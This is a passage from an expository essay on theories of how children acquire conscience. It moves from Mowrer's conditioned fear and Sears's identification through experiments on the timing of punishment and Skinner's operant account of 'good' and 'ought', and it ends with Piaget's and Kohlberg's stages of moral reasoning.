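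If conscience is conditioned anxiety, very anxious people should be unusually good. But according to *Moral Development*, neurotic children did not score consistently higher than normal children on guilt or moral judgment, and were no better at resisting the temptation to be dishonest. Neurotic people do sometimes feel guilty about things most people around them consider harmless, and childhood punishment is a plausible cause. So Mowrer's mechanism may explain particular irrational inhibitions better than it explains a sound conscience.

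### The Yale account: approval and imitation

Children also want to be like their parents, and psychologists at Yale tried to explain this by reward rather than fear. In *Social Learning and Imitation* (1941), Miller and his colleague John Dollard described a small boy whose older brother runs to the door when he hears their father come home, because the father often brings candy. The younger boy does not recognize his father's footsteps, but one day he happens to run after his brother and gets candy too. He then starts to run whenever his brother does, and later copies his brother in other situations. On this view, imitation is an ordinary habit in which the other person's act is the cue, copying is the response, and the candy is the reinforcement.

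This explains why a child copies someone who is present. A child alone needs another reason to act as a parent would. Robert Sears, who had worked with Miller and Dollard at Yale, proposed secondary reinforcement. Once a mother's voice, gestures and smile have become rewarding in themselves, a child whose mother is away or withholds affection can produce some of these rewards by doing what she does. A girl may rock a doll the way her mother would, or tell herself "good girl" in her mother's tone. If she copies her mother's approval, she may also copy her disapproval and scold herself after doing wrong. Sears and others called this identification, a term they took from Freud.

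Sears's account fills two gaps in Mowrer's. Mowrer explained why a child avoids a forbidden act, but fear does not explain well why a child would comfort a crying friend when nobody expects it. In Sears's account, self-praise could reinforce such kindness. Sears could also explain why guilt so often takes the form of self-criticism, which Mowrer's simple biscuit jar example does not explain.

But the account works only if self-praise keeps its power, and Skinner left open whether approval does. A child who praises herself gets nothing else for it, so the words should lose their effect unless her parents keep giving her real affection. Sears could reply that most parents do, and that a child hears many kinds of approval from many people over the years. This may well be true, but it makes conscience depend on regular outside support, and psychologists had defined internalization as behavior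 that does not need such support.

### What mothers reported

Sears, Eleanor Maccoby and Harry Levin tested this account in *Patterns of Child Rearing* (1957). They interviewed 379 mothers of kindergarten children in two New England suburbs about how they fed, trained, praised and punished their children. They also asked what each child did after misbehaving, for example whether the child confessed, hid or seemed unhappy, and used the answers to rate the child's conscience.

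Sears thought that a mother could withdraw love effectively only if she had first given it. The child of a warm mother loses something when she turns cold for a while, and so has a reason to copy her and win back her approval. As he predicted, the interviews showed signs of conscience most often in children whose mothers were warm and also often punished them by withdrawing love. Withdrawing love did not have the same effect when the mother was cold.

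The result was impressive because Sears had a reason to expect the combination to matter. But the same mother described both her discipline and her child's conscience, and a warm mother may be more inclined to notice remorse, or to read it into a child who merely looks frightened. The researchers also could not tell whether the discipline or the conscience came first, since a child who is easily upset by a mother's coldness gives her a good reason to use coldness as a punishment. Confession is also a doubtful sign of conscience, because a child may have learned that owning up leads to a lighter punishment.

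### Early and late punishment

Laboratory researchers could avoid these problems by mildly punishing children themselves and watching what happened. They were particularly interested in the timing of the punishment, because Mowrer's account leads to a prediction about it that common sense does not.

Suppose a boy takes a biscuit in four steps: he looks at the jar, reaches, picks up a biscuit and eats it. Suppose also that punishment attaches 8 units of fear to the step at which it comes, that this amount halves with each step further back, and that the boy keeps going as long as his fear stays below 5. If his mother scolds him as he reaches, his fear next time will be 4 when he looks and 8 when he reaches, so he will stop before he picks up a biscuit. If she scolds him while he is eating, his fear next time will be 1 when he looks, 2 when he reaches, 4 when he picks up the biscuit and 8 when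 he eats it, so he will not stop until he is already eating.

The numbers are only an illustration of how the same scolding could produce either restraint or remorse. A child stopped early becomes anxious in time to resist, while a child caught afterward becomes anxious after the deed, which looks like guilt but doesn't prevent the misbehavior. This could explain why children's distress after wrongdoing is only moderately related to their rule-keeping. Parents usually find out about misbehavior when it is over, so most of their punishments would come too late to teach restraint. For example, a child whose mother says "wait until your father gets home" might mainly learn to dread the father's arrival.

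Animal experiments had already shown that punishment becomes less effective the longer it is delayed. Solomon cites results from runways, lever boxes and shuttle boxes (cages in which the animal avoids shock by crossing from one side to the other). He believed that work with dogs could help explain conscience in children. Vassar College's chronology entry *February 28, 1962* (1962) lists his lecture there on "Conscience and Resistance to Temptation in Dogs and Children".

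Solomon, Turner and Lessac published the main experiment in 1968. They gave puppies a choice between horsemeat, which puppies love, and ordinary dry food, and swatted them with a rolled-up newspaper for going to the meat. They swatted some puppies at once, some after five seconds of eating, and others after fifteen. Later the experimenters left each hungry puppy alone with the meat. The puppies swatted at once held out longest, and those swatted after fifteen seconds gave in soonest. Puppies punished early hesitated before eating the meat but seemed fairly calm once they started, while those punished late started readily and looked frightened afterward.

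The result closely matches Mowrer's prediction, and the experimenters controlled the timing of the punishment exactly. The late-punished puppies had previously been swatted at the same point in the meal, so their behavior need not be read as guilt.

Justin Aronfreed and Arthur Reber did a similar experiment with schoolboys in 1965. In each trial, the experimenter showed a boy two toys, one attractive and one dull, and asked him to choose one. The experimenter expressed disapproval whenever a boy chose the attractive toy, for some boys as they reached for it and for others after they had picked it up. The experimenter then left the boy alone with another such pair. Most of the boys who had met disapproval early did not pick up the attractive toy, while most of the others did.

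Both groups had heard the same disapproval about the same kind of toy. If the boys had just worked out what the adult wanted and complied, a difference of a few seconds should hardly have mattered. Without Mowrer's theory, it is hard to see why anyone would have expected it to matter. The main limitation is that the test came soon after the training, in the same place and with the same sort of toys, so it provides little evidence about whether a boy's restraint would last or spread to other situations.

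### Parke and the effect of a reason

In 1969 Ross Parke published a larger experiment on forbidden toys, *Effectiveness of Punishment as an Interaction of Intensity, Timing, Agent Nurturance, and Cognitive Structuring*, in which he varied the four factors named in the title. Young schoolboys heard a buzzer as punishment for choosing certain toys. It was loud for some boys and soft for others, and it sounded either before or after the boy touched the toy. The experimenter had been friendly to some of the boys beforehand and neutral to others. "Cognitive structuring" meant giving a reason. Some boys were only told not to touch the toys, while others also heard that the toys might break. Then the experimenter left, and a hidden observer recorded whether and for how long each boy touched the forbidden toys.

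Among the boys who got little explanation, the results were what a conditioning theorist would expect. Early punishment worked better than late, loud better than soft, and punishment from a friendly adult better than punishment from a neutral one. The boys who had heard the reason did less touching, and it made little difference whether the buzzer came early or late.

The effect of timing was the best evidence for the theory of conditioned fear, because it seemed to show that fear becomes attached to whatever the child is doing at the moment of punishment. But one sentence telling the boys that the toys were fragile largely removed the effect, which is a serious problem for the theory. The late-punished boys who heard this reason had felt the same fear, at the same unhelpful moment, as the late-punished boys who did not, yet they held back much as the early-punished boys did. The simplest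 explanation is that they understood what they were not supposed to do and why, and acted on that understanding.

Aronfreed replied that anxiety can attach to thoughts as well as to movements. When an adult says "these toys might break", the child thinks about touching them, and the anxiety attaches to that thought even if the punishment is late. Later the child thinks about touching the toys, becomes anxious, and stops. Aronfreed used words to explain how late punishment could still work, and otherwise kept Mowrer's mechanism. Eysenck's suggestion about the word "naughty" works in a similar way.

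The reply is reasonable, and Parke's result does not refute it. The boys who heard a reason also heard the buzzer, so the experiment does not show that reasons work without punishment. But the reply changes the theory a good deal. An adult can express the same rule in many sentences, and the child has to see that they mean the same thing and that "might break" applies to one toy and not another. The learning theorists had no account of how children do this. If fear attaches to the rule as the child understands it, no one can predict the child's conduct without knowing what the child understands.

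Another explanation is that a reason affects what the child pays attention to. According to an article published by CYC-Net, a traumatic punishment such as a ritualized spanking can draw a child's attention away from the misdeed and toward the punishment, and few experts now advise parents to rely on punishment alone once a child has begun to master language. Parke's results apply only to children who can follow an explanation, so the timing of punishment may still matter a great deal for a one-year-old, as it does for a puppy.

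### Why the child-rearing studies were disappointing

If punishment and affection create conscience, children's consciences should differ according to how their parents treated them. Many researchers looked for such differences after 1957. Kohlberg's *Moral Development* reports that the results were unstable. Parental practices that correlated with resistance to temptation in one situation usually did not correlate with it in another. Practices that correlated with guilt in projective tests, in which a child completes a story about wrongdoing, did not correlate with actual good conduct. Guilt in the stories did not consistently predict resistance to temptation either.

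Researchers also did not find that children who were punished more felt more guilt. Physical punishment had a small positive correlation with how often children imagined punishment as the result of a misdeed, but not with reactions that look more like guilt. Some children whose parents said they never hit them told stories full of punishment. Withdrawal of love, which Sears had thought especially important, was not related to self-critical guilt. For this finding, Kohlberg relied on a review by Martin Hoffman, whose own research on discipline supported explaining to children how their acts affect other people.

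The evidence for parental warmth was stronger. Warmth correlated with acceptance of conventional moral rules, as measured by tests of guilt and moral judgment. But it also helped children learn rules that have nothing to do with morality, which Kohlberg took as evidence against a separate faculty of conscience. This finding counts more against Freud than against learning theorists such as Sears. If a warm parent's approval is a powerful reinforcer, it should strengthen table manners as well as honesty.

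Studies of Israeli kibbutzim, where children lived communally, raised a similar question about identification. The children saw their parents in the evenings and on holidays, but caretakers, teachers and other children did most of the rule enforcement. Researchers found few clear differences between these children and city children in moral judgment, guilt or everyday self-control. This is evidence against the idea that conscience requires a special bond with a parent who makes the rules. A learning theorist could easily accept this finding, since a caretaker's smile can also become a secondary reinforcer.

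Defenders of conditioned fear replied more generally that Mowrer's theory concerns what happens within seconds of an act. No mother can remember in an interview whether she usually scolded her child before or after he took a biscuit, and two mothers who report the same amount of punishment might have timed it very differently. The measures of conscience were also as crude as any single honesty test, so one would expect weak correlations even if the theory were correct.

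This defense is fair, but if the theory can be tested only by controlling the timing of punishment in a laboratory, the evidence for it covers only short periods, and the claim that childhood punishment creates an adult conscience has almost no direct support. Kohlberg reached roughly this conclusion. He accepted that experimenters could strongly affect children's resistance to temptation by changing how they punished them, but he found few clear or lasting effects of parents' punishments and rewards on later moral behavior. He thought reinforcement could explain why children conform in the short run but not how they develop morally.

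Kohlberg had a rival theory to defend and may have dismissed the emotional side of conscience too quickly. Kochanska and Aksan later ran three longitudinal studies of about 100 families each, observing the children repeatedly instead of relying on one interview or test. They found that young children's guilt and rule-keeping were fairly consistent across situations and moderately stable over time. They also measured how children reacted to unfamiliar and slightly threatening things, and treated a fearful temperament as a likely basis for guilt. Much like Mowrer, they reasoned that most children feel anxious after doing wrong and that this feeling discourages them from doing it again. But they also emphasized effortful control, the ability to hold back deliberately from something one wants to do, and cited evidence that children cooperate more willingly when parents use gentle discipline and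 little force. If punishment supplied the fear, one would expect the opposite, at least for children who are not very fearful to begin with.

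## Skinner's operant account of values

Skinner argued against punishment for most of his career and would have liked the evidence for gentle discipline. He also denied that fear makes children behave. He argued in the utopian novel *Walden Two* (1948), *Science and Human Behavior* (1953), and *Beyond Freedom and Dignity* (1971) that the consequences of past acts determine what a person does next, and that words such as "good" and "ought" refer to those consequences.

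### Consequences instead of fear

In Mowrer's account, the girl at the biscuit jar pulls back after a slap because she is afraid. Skinner accepted that punishment could have this effect but denied that fear was a cause. He agreed that a sign of coming punishment can make a person sweat, speak curtly and lose interest in ordinary things. In his view, the word "anxiety" only classifies these changes, and anyone who wants to reduce the "effects of anxiety" must alter the circumstances that produced them.

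Skinner and Mowrer differ less than they seem to. Skinner's girl also pulls back because the feeling of reaching has become unpleasant and pulling back ends it. He allowed that the emotion may be unpleasant in itself, so a soldier who deserts may be escaping his own anxiety as well as the battle. A follower of Mowrer could fairly ask how this differs from saying that fear motivates the behavior. Skinner could answer that the emotion is one more stimulus, and that a full explanation has to include the events that gave it its effect on behavior. Mills (1998), in *Control*, describes radical behaviorists, with whom writers usually class Skinner, as holding that the mental and the physical are identical. So Skinner had no need to deny that the girl feels something.

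The larger difference between Mowrer and Skinner is in scope. Mowrer mainly explained what children avoid, while Skinner wanted one principle for everything they do. He compared reinforcement to natural selection: new acts appear, and their consequences select some and discard others, much as the environment selects among mutations. Catania (2003) sees Skinner's 1953 book, *Science and Human Behavior*, as the point at which he stopped taking physics as his model science and began to treat behavior as part of biology. Because natural selection has no goal, the comparison affects what Skinner could say about values. He wrote that a man jumps out of the way of a car because quick movement had good results in his own past and in that of his ancestors, not because he has chosen life over death. Skinner thought that past consequences also explain the behavior of people who seem to act on a value.

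### The case against punishment

Skinner reported an experiment that tested whether punishment subtracts what reinforcement adds. If it did, an animal with fifty rewarded responses and twenty-five punished ones should behave like an animal with twenty-five rewarded ones. After the rewards stopped, the experimenter punished the first few responses. The animal slowed down but sped up again when the punishment ended, and it eventually made as many responses as expected without punishment. Solomon's experiments with stronger shocks suggest that animals recover this way only after fairly mild punishment.

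Skinner distinguished three effects of punishment. First, a mother who pinches a child for giggling in church stops the giggling immediately, because the pinch triggers a reaction incompatible with laughing. Second, the start of a later giggle may bring back some of that reaction. Skinner explained guilt the same way. A child whose parents have often punished lying will sweat when telling a lie, which is roughly what a lie detector measures. The third effect, which he considered the most important, is the relief a child gets from doing something else instead.

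That relief has side effects. The child still wants to do the forbidden thing but also wants to avoid it, and may become timid or awkward as a result. A child who cannot tell when punishment will come is especially likely to waver. Anger and anxiety may become chronic, since the child cannot escape his or her own impulses. Besides ignoring bad behavior, Skinner suggested changing the situation that provokes it, rewarding something incompatible with it, or waiting, because young children outgrow some misbehavior as they develop. This last suggestion is a notable concession from a behaviorist, since it means that some conduct improves with age without training.

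*O behaviorismo de um ponto de vista Kohlberguiano*, a defense of Kohlberg against Skinner, objects that Skinner's opposition to punishment is pragmatic, not moral. This seems accurate. Skinner complained that punishment makes the group less efficient and less happy, but he did not argue that it wrongs the child. He would have had little objection to a punishment that worked permanently and had no side effects.

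### Self-control

Skinner treated self-control as behavior that changes one's own later behavior, rather than as an inner strength, as people usually think of it. It usually develops when an act has both pleasant and unpleasant consequences, as drinking does. A man who tends to overeat puts the candy out of sight. One who is losing his temper leaves the room, just as a parent might take an aggressive child away from other children. Someone who oversleeps sets the alarm clock on the far side of the bedroom. In each case one act makes another more or less likely, so Skinner could explain the behavior without appealing to willpower.

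Skinner was less sure that people can reward themselves. Sears had relied on self-praise to explain good conduct in private, but a girl can say "good girl" to herself after grabbing a toy as easily as after sharing one. Skinner's own example was a man who sees no friends until he has finished a piece of work. The man could go out at any moment, so something else must keep him working, perhaps past disapproval for enjoying himself too early. Skinner also doubted that the reward would make the man more likely to do similar work again.

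Skinner concluded that society is responsible for most self-control. Putting candy away is rewarding only because overeating has become unpleasant, and other people have usually helped to make it so. If a man announces a resolution and then breaks it, his friends will think less of him. In time, his own lapses may become unpleasant enough to hold him to the resolution even when he is alone. This is the closest Skinner came to explaining internalization, and on his account the effect wears off unless somebody occasionally disapproves again.

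The account also conflicts with Skinner's advice that parents give up punishment. He wrote that punishment is the main source of self-control, so a society that followed his advice would need another way to teach children to wait and hold back.

### A utopia and a laboratory

In *Walden Two*, Skinner imagined such a society. Frazier, who designed the novel's community, explains that children of three or four are given lollipops in the morning, dipped in powdered sugar so that a single lick will show. A child who has not licked the lollipop may eat it later in the day. The children learn to put the lollipops out of sight and to notice that this makes waiting easier. Later they wear the lollipops around their necks for hours. Older children come in hungry and must stand in front of bowls of hot soup for five minutes before they eat. Frazier says that ethical training is complete by the age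 of six.

*Éthique et société dans l'œuvre de B.F. Skinner* describes Skinner's project as an alternative to control by unpleasant means, based mainly on positive reinforcement. The lollipop exercise only partly fits this description. A child who licks the lollipop loses it, and in 1953 Skinner gave taking candy from a baby as an example of punishment by removal. The novel is fiction, and its claim about age six has no data behind it. The behavioral psychologist John Staddon ranks the phenomena Skinner and his students discovered among the most important developments in psychology in a century. But he thinks Skinner's impatience to improve society led him to extrapolate rashly from the animal laboratory to education, law and parenthood.

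Sidney Bijou and Donald Baer applied operant principles more systematically in *Child Development I* (1961). They defined psychological development as progressive change in the way a child's behavior interacts with the environment. On this definition, age explains nothing by itself. A six-year-old shares more readily than a three-year-old because of three more years of experience and a more mature body. On this view, moral development needs no principles of its own, and researchers should be able to produce small parts of it in experiments.

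Nathan Azrin and Ogden Lindsley had already used reinforcement to teach children to cooperate in *The Reinforcement of Cooperation Between Children* (1956). They seated ten pairs of children, aged seven to twelve, on opposite sides of a table with three holes in front of each child. When both children put a stylus into matching holes at almost the same moment, a jelly bean dropped into a cup that either could reach. Nobody told the children to cooperate, but every pair learned to do so within ten minutes. Cooperation declined when the candy stopped and recovered almost immediately when it started again. Baer found a similar pattern in 1962, when he stopped a cartoon each time a five-year-old boy sucked his thumb. The boy sucked his thumb less, but resumed when the cartoons ran without interruption.

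The apparatus rewarded the pairs for good timing, not for dividing the candy fairly. Eight pairs shared it almost from the start anyway. In the other two, one child took all the candy until the partner refused to cooperate, and then they agreed to share. This fits Skinner's view that fairness comes from what other people will put up with. But the eight pairs that shared at once had probably learned to do so long before the experiment, so the results do not show how children learn fairness. They also do not show internalization, since the cooperation depended on the candy.

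### "Good" and "ought"

Skinner used "good" in two connected ways. Something is good for a person if it reinforces what that person does. By 1971 he was putting this as "Good things are positive reinforcers," as the B. F. Skinner Foundation quotes him. An act is good or right to the extent that it reinforces other members of the group, and bad or wrong to the extent that they find it unpleasant. A boy who clears the table may dislike doing it, but by this account the act is good because his family likes it. The philosopher Max Hocutt, who defends Skinner, adds that acts of justice count as good because they lead other people to reinforce them.

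Skinner admitted that people do not apply these labels consistently. A group may go on condemning an act long after it has stopped bothering anyone, and people who benefit from violence may approve of it when everyone else does not. He argued that people praise acts that do nothing for them, as when strangers applaud a rescue, because their community teaches them to, and that it does so because praise makes rescues more common. Each person loses something by submitting to such control but gains by helping to control everyone else, and in a stable group the gains and losses roughly balance.

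Skinner's treatment of reasons bears on Parke's finding that a short explanation made late punishment as effective as early punishment. Skinner imagined a child using a knife dangerously. A parent can take the knife away, spank or shame the child, or explain what happens to people who cut toward themselves. Skinner held that the explanation describes consequences and works only because the child has a long history of benefiting from instructions. Like Aronfreed in his reply to Parke, Skinner left open how a child understands an unfamiliar explanation.

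"Ought" is more difficult, because many philosophers hold that science deals with facts and cannot say what anyone ought to do. Skinner replied that many statements containing "ought" are predictions. He analyzed "You ought to take an umbrella" as three claims:

- keeping dry is reinforcing to you;
- an umbrella keeps you dry in the rain;
- it is going to rain.

Skinner translated "You ought to love your neighbor" into two claims, that the approval of other people is reinforcing to you and that your group approves of loving one's neighbor. He held that scientists can check both. He added that people also use "ought" to make someone do something, and in that case it is a concealed command.

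### When the group punishes the right act

Noam Chomsky attacked the scientific standing of Skinner's claims in The New York Review of Books, but Skinner's account of "ought" has a problem even if the science is sound. Suppose a class torments a new boy who stammers. Whenever a girl sits with him at lunch, her friends mock her and leave her out of their games. The teachers do not notice, and her parents tell her to stay out of it. Most people would say she ought to sit with him anyway.

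On Skinner's analysis, "You ought to sit with him" means that her group approves of it and that she will enjoy their approval. Her group disapproves, so the statement is false, while "You ought to leave him alone" is true. If "ought" is a concealed command, neither statement is true or false, and the person who urges her to be kind is doing the same kind of thing as the bully who warns her off. Either way, Skinner seems to confuse what a group rewards with what is right. The defense of Kohlberg includes this among its objections, arguing that Skinner overlooks moral obligation and emphasizes usefulness at the expense of justice.

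A Skinnerian can easily explain why the girl might do it. Perhaps her grandmother praised her for similar kindness, or the boy's relief is rewarding to her. But neither explanation shows that she is right. Skinner recognized this, writing that ethics is usually concerned with justifying a group's practices, whereas he was describing them. He also pointed out that philosophers have the same difficulty. If someone says that an act is right because it increases human happiness, we can still ask why happiness should be the standard. This is a fair challenge, but it does not make the translation of "ought" any more accurate.

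A better reply is that we should also count people other than the girl's classmates and effects that come after lunchtime. In *Beyond Freedom and Dignity*, Skinner warned about rewards whose bad effects come later. He considered the remark that it is better to be a conscious slave than a happy one, and agreed that the real danger is slavery designed so well that nobody rebels. A Skinnerian can therefore criticize a practice that everyone currently accepts. A class that allows this kind of cruelty may turn on any of its members next, so "You ought to sit with him" could be a true prediction that sitting with him would be better for all of them, including her.

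Skinner's account can condemn children for tormenting a boy who stammers only if it can predict that the cruelty will eventually hurt them too. If they torment only children who stammer, and none of them ever will, that prediction fails, but the cruelty does not become acceptable. One could count the boy's suffering equally with everyone else's enjoyment, but the judgment would then depend on the rule that everyone counts equally, which Skinner has not derived from reinforcement. His own broader standard, the survival of the culture, does not help either. He conceded that some groups may survive only if many of their members submit to slavery, and he did not urge anyone to adopt survival as a value.

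Hocutt defends Skinner against a related objection by the philosopher G. E. Moore, who held that no natural property can define "good". Hocutt argues that Moore would be right if the definition were supposed to give what logicians call the word's connotation. But people can sensibly ask whether water is H2O, and it is still H2O. Likewise, Skinner could be right that goodness is reinforcement even though the words differ in meaning. The case of the stammering boy raises a different problem. The girl's act is right but her group punishes it, so "right" and "what the group reinforces" do not apply to the same acts.

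The most consistent Skinnerian position is probably to accept this result. On this view, people who condemn the class have learned different standards from a different group. Their condemnation is another attempt at control, perhaps a useful one, and no further fact makes the class wrong. Staddon instead argues in *Values* that a successful culture must believe in some things it cannot prove, and that science, including the science of behavior, does not establish what is good or bad.

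## Piaget's and Kohlberg's case against moral training by reward, 1932 to 1969

Skinner could explain why a girl might sit with a boy her classmates torment, but not why it would be right to do so. Jean Piaget and Lawrence Kohlberg believed that children gradually work out for themselves why an act is right. They thought that a young child equates "wrong" with "punished", but an older child can see that a punishment is unfair. Kohlberg argued that more rewards and punishments could not bring about this change, because what a child learns from a punishment depends on how the child already understands it. Psychologists call their view that children construct their own moral understanding the cognitive-developmental approach.

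### Piaget's marbles and broken cups

In *The Moral Judgment of the Child* (1932), Piaget began with the game of marbles. Children mostly learn it from other children, so he could study their ideas about rules that parents had not trained them to keep. He asked Swiss children to teach him the game, then asked whether they could make up a new rule, whether it would be fair, and where the old rules had come from. According to Kohlberg's *Moral Development*, some said that nobody could ever change the rules, which had existed since the beginning of time, and that God, the head of state or their fathers had handed them down. MoralEdK12, a website on moral education, quotes a ten-year-old named Ben, who had no idea of fairness apart from the existing rules and rejected an invented one: "A fair rule is one that is in the game."

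Piaget thought that children between about three and eight have trouble separating facts about the world from things people have decided, which he called "realism", and telling their own view of events from other people's, which he called "egocentrism". He thought they also believe that their parents know everything. To such a child, in his view, a parent's rule seems as fixed as a physical fact.

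Piaget also told children pairs of stories and asked which child had been naughtier. *Kohlberg's Stages of Moral Development* (Crain, 1985) describes a pair in which one boy breaks 15 cups while trying to help his mother, and another breaks one cup while trying to steal cookies. Younger children thought the first boy had done worse, since he broke more. From about ten or eleven, children were more likely to judge by the boys' intentions. Simply Psychology's *Piaget's Theory of Moral Development* adds that younger children believe in "immanent justice", the idea that misdeeds are automatically punished by later misfortune. If a boy steals apples and then falls into a stream, they think he fell because he stole.

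A behaviorist could explain the answers about the cups by how parents react. Most parents probably make more fuss about 15 broken cups than about one, so a young child learns to connect greater damage with greater blame. Later, parents begin to accept "I was only trying to help" as an excuse, and the child learns that too. Piaget's stories show that children's judgments change with age, but they do not identify the cause.

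Piaget's explanation was that children move from one kind of morality to another. Snarey and Samuelson (2014) contrast the two in *Lawrence Kohlberg's Revolutionary Ideas*. In "heteronomous" morality, fairness means obeying authorities, and a wrongdoer should suffer for what he did. In "autonomous" morality, fairness means cooperating on terms everyone has agreed to, and a punishment should fit the offense by returning it in kind. A younger child might want a boy who lied to get a spanking, while an older one might suggest that nobody believe him for a while.

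Piaget thought that children make this move mainly by dealing with one another. *Le jugement moral chez l'enfant* describes it as a move from unilateral respect, which involves coercion, to mutual respect between children who cooperate. A father can end an argument by giving an order, but two boys arguing over a marble have to find an arrangement they can both accept. Piaget wrote that the sense of justice "requires nothing more for its development than mutual respect and solidarity" among children.

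If Piaget was right, parents who rely on rewards and punishments may slow their children's moral development. A child who always hears "because I said so" gets more practice at obeying than at working out what is fair. Piaget expected unusually coercive parents to hold a child at the earlier morality, and he advised teachers to talk with children as equals instead of imposing rules on them.

### Kohlberg's dilemmas and his six stages

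Kohlberg came to the subject as a graduate student at the University of Chicago in the 1950s. The biographical entry *Kohlberg, Lawrence* describes him as dissatisfied with behaviorism, with psychoanalysis and with the training of good character as it was then taught. Piaget's children had changed their thinking at about ten or eleven, and Kohlberg wanted to know what happened after that. For his 1958 dissertation he interviewed 72 boys aged 10, 13 and 16 from middle- and lower-class Chicago families. (Crain gives this number. Kohlberg later wrote of 75 boys, and Snarey and Samuelson give 84.)

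In Kohlberg's best-known story, a woman is dying of cancer, and a druggist in her town has discovered a drug that might save her. The druggist paid $200 for the ingredients and charges $2,000 for a small dose. Her husband, Heinz, can borrow only about half the price, and the druggist refuses to lower it or let him pay later. Heinz breaks into the store and steals the drug. Should he have done that? *Indoctrination versus Relativity in Value Education* (Kohlberg, 1971) reports a survey in which 75 percent of a representative sample of American adults called the theft wrong, though most said they might do it themselves.

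Kohlberg was more interested in a boy's reasons than in whether he answered yes or no. He asked why, then followed up with questions such as whether Heinz had violated the druggist's rights and what sentence a judge should give Heinz. From the answers he constructed six moral stages, or successive ways of reasoning about right and wrong. For each stage he described the motive people at that stage give for obeying rules.

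| Stage | Motive for obeying rules | How the reasoning applies to Heinz |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Punishment and obedience | To avoid punishment | Stealing is bad because you get punished for it. |
| 2. Exchange | To get rewards and have favors returned | He may need his wife to look after the children, but he may not be able to stand prison. |
| 3. Good relationships | To avoid other people's disapproval and dislike | He is a good man for wanting to save someone he loves. |
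| 4. Law and order | To avoid censure by legitimate authorities, and the guilt that follows | If everyone with a good reason broke the law, there would be chaos. |
| 5. Social contract | To keep the respect of an impartial spectator who cares about the community's welfare | People should change bad laws democratically, but her right to live comes before property. |
| 6. Universal principles | To avoid condemning oneself | Even the druggist would put life first if he did not know whose place he would occupy. |

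Kohlberg grouped the stages into three levels. At the preconventional level (stages 1 and 2), children think of rules as external and as having consequences for them. At the conventional level (stages 3 and 4), people identify with their family or society and want to uphold its expectations. At the postconventional or "principled" level (stages 5 and 6), they ask whether those expectations are right.

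People at different stages can give the same answer. A child at stage 1 and an adult at stage 4 may both say that Heinz was wrong because theft is against the law. The child can add only that Heinz could go to jail, while the adult can explain what would happen to a society that ignored its laws. Bush and Mosteller's learning rule takes only the act and its consequence as input, so it would treat these two answers as the same response.

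The behaviorists' explanations of moral conduct all fit in this table, mostly near the top. Mowrer's girl, who pulls her hand back from the biscuit jar because she fears a slap, acts from the motive of stage 1. Skinner translated "You ought to love your neighbor" into a claim about what the group approves and how much you enjoy its approval, which is close to stage 3. So Kohlberg could agree that behaviorists had described something real, but he objected that they had mistaken the way children think for the whole of morality.

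Kohlberg's list of motives does not by itself rule out a behaviorist account. He described it as a series of "degrees of internalization of moral sanctions", and Sears could have explained the stage 6 motive, avoiding self-condemnation, as a child's copying of parental disapproval. The change is clearer in what people think is valuable. When Kohlberg asked a boy named Tommy, at age ten, whether it is better to save one important person or many unimportant ones, Tommy chose the many, because together they have more furniture than one man does. At 13, asked about a dying woman who wanted a doctor to end her pain, he said that her husband could get a new wife, "but it's not really the same". At 16 he answered the same question by saying that a person's relationship to a family is unlike that of any animal. Kohlberg scored these answers as stages 1, 2 and 3. Tommy had a different idea of what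 a life is worth at each age, which is hard to describe as an increase in any one response.

### One order for everyone

Kohlberg claimed that people always go through the stages in the same order. They may move at any speed and stop at any point, but they cannot skip a stage. He thought the order was partly logical, because people must understand exchange before they can understand what they are entitled to expect of one another, as at stages 3 and 4, and must understand those expectations before they can ask which ones a good society should uphold. Such thinking takes intelligence, and Kohlberg reported that all the morally advanced children were bright, although many bright children were not morally advanced.

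If Kohlberg was right about the order of the stages, behaviorists had to explain why children everywhere follow it. In the laboratory, what an animal learns first depends on what the experimenter rewards first. Parents rarely praise a child for reasoning that one should help only people who return the favor, yet according to Kohlberg children everywhere reason this way before they care about being good. Crain points out that it is hard to imagine parents and teachers teaching each new stage in order.

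A behaviorist could reply that children everywhere meet the lessons in much the same order. Toddlers are slapped or given biscuits before they can follow an explanation. They trade toys with playmates a little later, and deal with laws and officials later still. Bijou and Baer had defined development as a change in how a child's behavior interacts with the environment, and their definition allows all children to change in the same order. Kohlberg's own explanation was similar, since he thought the order was universal partly because every society has families, an economy and laws. Experimenters could distinguish the two explanations by testing whether adults can change the order by changing what they reward, and they began doing this in the 1960s.

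Kohlberg used his dilemmas abroad to see whether the stages came in the same order. In a Taiwanese village he asked boys of 10 to 13 about a man whose wife is starving and who cannot pay for food. Many said he should steal it, because if she died he would have to pay for an expensive funeral. In a village of the Atayal, an aboriginal people of Taiwan for whom funerals matter less, boys said he should steal it because he needed her to cook for him. Kohlberg scored both answers as stage 2, because he separated the content of moral beliefs, which differs between cultures, from the form of the reasoning, which he thought did not.

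Kohlberg found that at ten, middle-class city boys in the United States, Taiwan and Mexico all used stage 1 the most and each higher stage less. By 16 the American boys had nearly reversed this order, although few used stage 6. The boys in Taiwan and Mexico developed somewhat more slowly and used stage 5 less. In two isolated villages, one in Turkey and one in Yucatan, conventional reasoning increased between 10 and 16 but did not clearly overtake preconventional reasoning. He found no important differences in moral development between Catholics, Protestants, Jews, Buddhists, Muslims and atheists.

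These comparisons could not prove that any individual goes through the stages in order, because Kohlberg mostly compared different boys at different ages. They also left girls out. When he and others retested the same teenagers every three years, the results were ambiguous. Most stayed at the same stage or moved up one, but a few seemed to skip a stage and some moved backward.

Kohlberg decided that his scoring had depended too much on what people concluded and not enough on how they reasoned. He and his colleagues wrote a stricter manual using the interviews of seven boys from his original group, then applied it to 51 others whom they had retested over 20 years. None of these boys skipped a stage, and only about three (6 percent) showed signs of moving backward. Other long-term studies had similar results, though in two of them up to 15 percent moved backward.

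Using separate boys to write the manual and to test it was a sensible precaution, but the later agreement is less impressive because Kohlberg changed the definitions in response to earlier data that contradicted him. The stricter scoring also changed the results. Now stage 4 became the most common stage only when the men were in their twenties and thirties, and stage 5 appeared in the mid-twenties and never became common. Kohlberg dropped stage 6 from the manual because researchers were not finding people who consistently reasoned that way and his interviews could not distinguish it from stage 5.

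The lower stages have held up better than the upper ones. Snarey and Samuelson report that researchers have found the first four stages in virtually all cultures, and some principled reasoning in all complex societies with elaborate systems of education, such as India and Japan. But the principles are more varied than the ones Kohlberg had in mind. Philosophers objected to the top of the sequence for another reason. A later philosophical encyclopedia entry, also titled *Moral Development*, describes their annoyance that Kohlberg's data seemed to confirm Kant's ethics and disconfirm rivals such as utilitarianism, the view that right acts are those that bring about the most happiness. If Kohlberg put stage 6 at the top partly because he agreed with Kant, someone at stage 5 may be no less mature than someone at stage 6.

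### The argument against socialization by reinforcement

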